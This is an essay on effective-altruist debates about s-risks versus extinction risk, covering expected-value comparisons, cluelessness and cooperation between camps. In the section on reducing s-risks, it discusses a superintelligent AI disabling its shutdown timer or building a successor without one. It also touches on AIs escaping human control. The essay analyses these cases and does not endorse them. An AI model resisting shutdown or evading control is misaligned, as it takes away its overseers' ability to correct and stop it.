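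### Comparing s-risks with extinction

Some invented numbers show how the criteria combine. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance of happening and an s-risk has a 0.1% chance, which makes the s-risk 100 times less likely. Suppose also that a million dollars would remove a thousandth of the extinction risk but a hundredth of the s-risk, perhaps because so few people have worked on s-risks that the easiest projects are still available. The chance that the money prevents each catastrophe is then

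extinction: 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001

s-risk: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

Although the money goes ten times further against s-risks than against extinction, it is still ten times less likely to prevent an s-risk than to prevent extinction. S-risks should therefore come first only if they are more than ten times as bad as extinction.

Whether s-risks are bad enough to take priority over extinction risks depends on moral views. Let a happy universe be worth 1 and an empty one 0, so that extinction is a loss of 1. A universe as full of misery as the happy one is of happiness is worth −*w*, where *w* is again the weight of suffering relative to happiness, so ending up there is a loss of 1 + *w*. Someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally will think the miserable universe is twice as bad as extinction, but it has to be ten times as bad to break even, which requires *w* = 9. For Daniel's universe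 with one miserable quarter, the loss is only a quarter of 1 + *w*, so *w* would have to exceed 39.

People who accept the Asymmetry, on which creating happy lives is at best neutral, reach a different answer much more quickly. They don't count it as a loss if future happy people never exist, so they think extinction is bad only because it harms people already alive. Cosmic suffering is easily more than ten times as bad as that harm.

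The comparison also depends on how good the future would otherwise be. As the Sentience Institute notes, putting extinction first assumes that human survival and expansion into space have a highly positive expected value. Suppose the average surviving future is worth only 0.1, because the good ones barely outnumber the bad. Extinction is then a loss of 0.1, while the miserable universe is a loss of 0.1 + *w*. With equal weights, the second loss is 1.1, or 11 times as large, so s-risks narrowly come first even for someone with no special concern about suffering.

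Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend a more hopeful view in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. But a positive expected value could still be small. In March 2025, EA Forum users debated whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures in which we survive. One commenter in the *Discussion Thread* (2025) thought the value of survival was positive, though "not robustly" so.

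### What could reduce s-risks?

Daniel first pointed out that some existing technical research on AI safety and some existing work on AI policy reduces s-risks as well as the risk of extinction, though a given project may matter far more for one than for the other. His toy example is a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. The shutdown wouldn't help if the AI wiped out humanity in its first week, but it would eventually end the suffering if the AI filled space with suffering minds.

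The timer would also limit how far the suffering could spread. Nothing travels faster than light, so the AI could reach only stars within 1,000 light years, while the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. But the AI would have a reason to disable the timer or to build a successor without one. As DiGiovanni explains, an AI evaluates plans by its current goals, so it will generally try to ensure that later versions of itself pursue those goals.

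Disaster shelters and defences against pandemics could save humanity from extinction, but Daniel argues that, "to a first approximation", they don't change how the future goes if humanity survives. They might make an s-risk slightly more likely, because a civilisation has to survive to cause one. If one surviving future in a hundred contains an s-risk, cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 9% raises the chance of an s-risk from 0.90% to 0.91%. Most people would accept that trade, but someone with a large enough *w* might not.

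The approximation could also be wrong. A plague that killed most people might leave the survivors poorer, more frightened and more willing to obey a tyrant. If so, preventing the plague would improve the future if humanity survives, as well as making survival more likely.

Daniel also suggested strengthening international cooperation, since conflict is one source of s-risks, and researching which broad efforts of this kind work. Such efforts could help in many different futures. DiGiovanni observes that targeted projects are generally less likely to backfire, because they change fewer things, but they depend more heavily on one account of how an s-risk would happen.

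In CLR's later guide, DiGiovanni is more doubtful than Daniel was about alignment, the central project in AI safety, which aims to get AI systems to do what humans intend. DiGiovanni argues that alignment seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. An aligned AI could serve a sadist, or people who don't care whether digital minds suffer. And an AI could escape human control without causing vast suffering, particularly if its developers had made it less prone to destructive conflict.

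Partial progress on alignment might even be dangerous, because a "near miss" can happen only with an AI that almost shares our values. The risk might therefore rise before it falls as alignment improves. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks, although solving alignment would remove some important dangers and give people more time to think about how to settle space.

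DiGiovanni considers research on cooperation between AI systems more robust. It may also be easier, since preventing the worst conflicts might require only rough influence over AIs' goals and how they bargain, whereas getting the risk of misalignment close to zero looks very hard. The claim about difficulty is plausible but mostly a guess, because nobody has yet had to prevent a conflict between superintelligent AIs.

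Work on s-risks also needs funding, and Daniel acknowledged that talk of cosmic suffering might be too weird to attract it. The history of AI safety encouraged him. Ten years before his talk, he said, people almost universally ridiculed or misrepresented worries about superintelligence, but by 2017 Bill Gates was endorsing a book that discussed paperclip maximisers and suffering simulations. This example shows that a strange cause can win support, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens, since we rarely hear about the causes that failed.

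### Who works on s-risks now?

In 2017 Daniel believed that FRI was the only effective altruist organisation that focused explicitly on s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering now works on them too. FRI's successor, CLR, published new research agendas in 2026, and DiGiovanni works there as a suffering-focused AI safety researcher.

With so few dedicated groups, the field still looks neglected, but counting only those groups can miss people who reduce s-risks while pursuing other goals. DiGiovanni's guide gives the example of political polarisation. Reducing it arguably reduces s-risks, and plenty of people already work on it because they want better government. Daniel made a similar point about AI safety, and thought the most neglected projects were those that would reduce s-risks without reducing other existential risks.

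People may now be doing more of this indirect work. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a shift in attention from AI takeover to extreme concentrations of power among humans, partly because alignment has turned out more promising than some people expected. People trying to prevent a permanent tyranny may be reducing s-risks even if they never use the term.

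### Can anyone predict effects on the far future?

The comparison so far depends on our being able to tell which actions will help. DiGiovanni discusses the objection, known as cluelessness, that we can't. The probability of s-risks may depend heavily on things we cannot foresee, and an action that looks helpful now could do harm later.

One reply concerns "persistent states", conditions of the world that last for a very long time once they begin. Examples might include a permanent world government or an AI with fixed goals and no rivals. If one such state is much more prone to s-risks than another, and events in the next few decades will decide between them, we only have to predict those decades. We would still need to know which state is safer, though, and that can be just as hard. Another approach is to leave more of the decisions to later generations, who will know more, and try to put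 them in a good position to decide.

DiGiovanni, writing personally on the EA Forum, is less hopeful and thinks longtermists act as though they are much more likely to have a positive long-term effect than they are. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* responds that it is "wildly premature" to treat complete cluelessness as settled. That may well be right, but a donor who stays open to learning more still has to decide where to send money this year.

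Masrani's *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* makes the more mathematical objection that the expected value of the future is undefined because the set of possible futures is infinite. But an infinite set of outcomes can have a defined expected value. If you toss a fair coin until it lands heads, the number of tosses has no upper limit, but the expected number is two. Some infinite sets of outcomes do lack an expected value, so Masrani needs a reason to think the future is one of them.

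Daniel takes cluelessness very seriously. He joined the discussion when Pablo (2019) shared a paper about it on the EA Forum, in the post *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*. In the paper, the philosopher Mogensen examines a rule for making decisions under deep uncertainty. The rule permits an option unless some alternative is better under every reasonable assignment of probabilities. If we are uncertain enough about the long-term effects of two charities, neither will be better under every assignment, so the rule permits donating to either.

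In the thread under Pablo's post, Daniel illustrated the uncertainty with technological growth. Many actions slightly affect its speed, which affects the risk of human extinction, and we don't know whether the overall effect is good or bad. He concluded that consequences alone provide no valid argument for giving to the Against Malaria Foundation over the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. In his view, such donations are valuable almost entirely for their symbolic and indirect benefits, such as maintaining a community's norms.

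Another commenter, Halstead, objected that the same reasoning seems to apply to our own interests, yet we have no trouble deciding not to wander into traffic. Daniel replied that we are much less clueless about our own lives, partly because we can correct our mistakes. You can quit a job that goes bad after ten years, but there may be nothing you can do if a child you saved from drowning grows up to be a dictator.

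Daniel made two exceptions to his scepticism. He thought we were justified in believing that avoiding human extinction and acquiring resources for longtermist goals both have positive expected value, though he considered neither claim obvious. In June 2023 he said he basically still believed this, and that he knew of no other type of action he would call "robustly positive", at least on a strictly consequentialist view. He added that particular attempts to prevent extinction could fail or make things worse.

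Reducing s-risks is not one of the two exceptions. Daniel may still think it worthwhile, since an action can be a good bet without being robustly positive, and longtermists could spend the resources they acquire on s-risks. But the exceptions suit people who are optimistic about the future. For someone who gives suffering enough weight, even avoiding extinction isn't robustly positive, because a longer future could contain more suffering.

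Vinding argues in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* that if we can't tell which actions have the best consequences, then consequences give us no reason against trying to be morally excellent people, which includes responding to suffering. This gives people who are clueless about consequences a way to live, but it gives them no reason to choose s-risk work over other responses to suffering.

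### How long a future, and how good?

The case for prioritising extinction risk usually relies on the enormous length of the future. Daniel (2021), in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, makes this case while comparing longtermists with people who mainly worry that scientific and economic progress will stall. If civilisation has 500 years left, growing at 3% a year instead of 2% means about 21 doublings instead of 14, which leaves the world roughly a hundred times richer. If it has billions of years left, physical limits will end this kind of growth long before then, so the difference becomes a "rounding error" and tiny changes in the probability of reaching that long future matter far more.

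The philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks longtermists exaggerate both existential risks and the value of reducing them, argues that this reasoning needs an extra assumption. If the risk of catastrophe is the same in every century, eliminating it for this century only adds one century to our average survival time, however high the risk is. For example, if the risk is one in six per century, the figure Ord gave for this one, we would survive five more centuries on average, and eliminating this century's risk would raise that to six. If the risk is one in a thousand, the average would rise from 999 to 1,000.

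The gain from reducing existential risk now becomes astronomical only if the risk later falls and stays low. If the risk after this century is one in a million per century, removing a one-in-six risk now adds about 167,000 centuries to humanity's future on average. Longtermists can give reasons to expect the risk to fall, such as the settlement of many planets or a trustworthy AI that prevents disasters. But high estimates of today's risk don't support that expectation, and if anything they make a safe future look less likely.

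Thorstad's arithmetic also applies to s-risks, since suffering on a cosmic scale takes time to spread. An empire of miserable digital workers that faced a one-in-six chance of collapse every century would probably never spread very far. The s-risks most worth worrying about are therefore those whose cause also makes them stable, such as an AI with locked-in goals.

Others accept that the future is long but object to judging our work only by how much it reduces existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, disputes the assumption that nearly all futures are either very good or almost worthless. If that were true, avoiding catastrophe would be nearly all that mattered. But different groups may divide up the future's resources, with some using them well and others badly, which would produce many outcomes in between. The paper also argues that improvements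 other than preventing catastrophe could last, because values, institutions and the distribution of resources might become locked in this century.

This argument supports work on s-risks. If a group with one per cent of the galaxy filled its share with suffering, the suffering would be enormous even if the future as a whole were excellent. But the argument also supports much other work, such as turning a decent future into a wonderful one. Whether preventing suffering or improving a decent future does more good per dollar depends on *w*, as the comparison with extinction did.

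### Did Daniel change his mind?

Daniel writes in his EA Forum profile that he doesn't endorse CLR's "suffering-focused" stance. This is the closest thing to a change in his published views, but he may never have held that stance, since his talk described it as FRI's commitment without saying that he shared it. He had also argued that people with many different values should want to prevent s-risks, and someone who rejects suffering-focused ethics can consistently agree.

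Daniel's attention has since moved, however. Of his listed Forum posts, which run from 2017 to 2023, only the 2017 talk has s-risks in its title. Most of the others are about research questions, grants and how to run a community. In his 2021 comparison of longtermism with the study of progress, he names misaligned AI and engineered pandemics among longtermists' main worries and doesn't mention s-risks, although he does cite factory farming as a way progress might be horrible for some. He now works for Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Versions of his profile describe him as its chief of staff and as a member of a team for projects that matter if powerful AI arrives soon.

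### Working together despite disagreement

Daniel didn't expect his talk to convince everyone. He thought some people who cared about the far future would keep working to prevent extinction and others would keep working on s-risks, and that the two groups should cooperate. He compared them to passengers on a long drive, with a hellish thunderstorm on one part of the horizon and a beautiful summer day on another. Some mainly want to avoid the storm, and others want to reach the sunshine. Since nobody can see the roads far ahead, he suggested they compare maps and agree on how to handle their disagreements "without derailing the vehicle".

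DiGiovanni gives the example of people worried about suffering who lobby governments against space exploration while others lobby for it. If the two campaigns cancel out, both sides have wasted their money. They might do better to agree to allow space settlement with strong protections for any minds it creates, which would give each side much of what it wants.

Such a deal is hard to make because nobody can sign for a whole movement, and hard to enforce because the settlement would come long after the signatories had died. People working today can cooperate more easily, by funding the parts of AI safety that both sides value and avoiding projects that the other side would consider a disaster. Daniel does something similar by staying on CLR's board even though he rejects its view of ethics.
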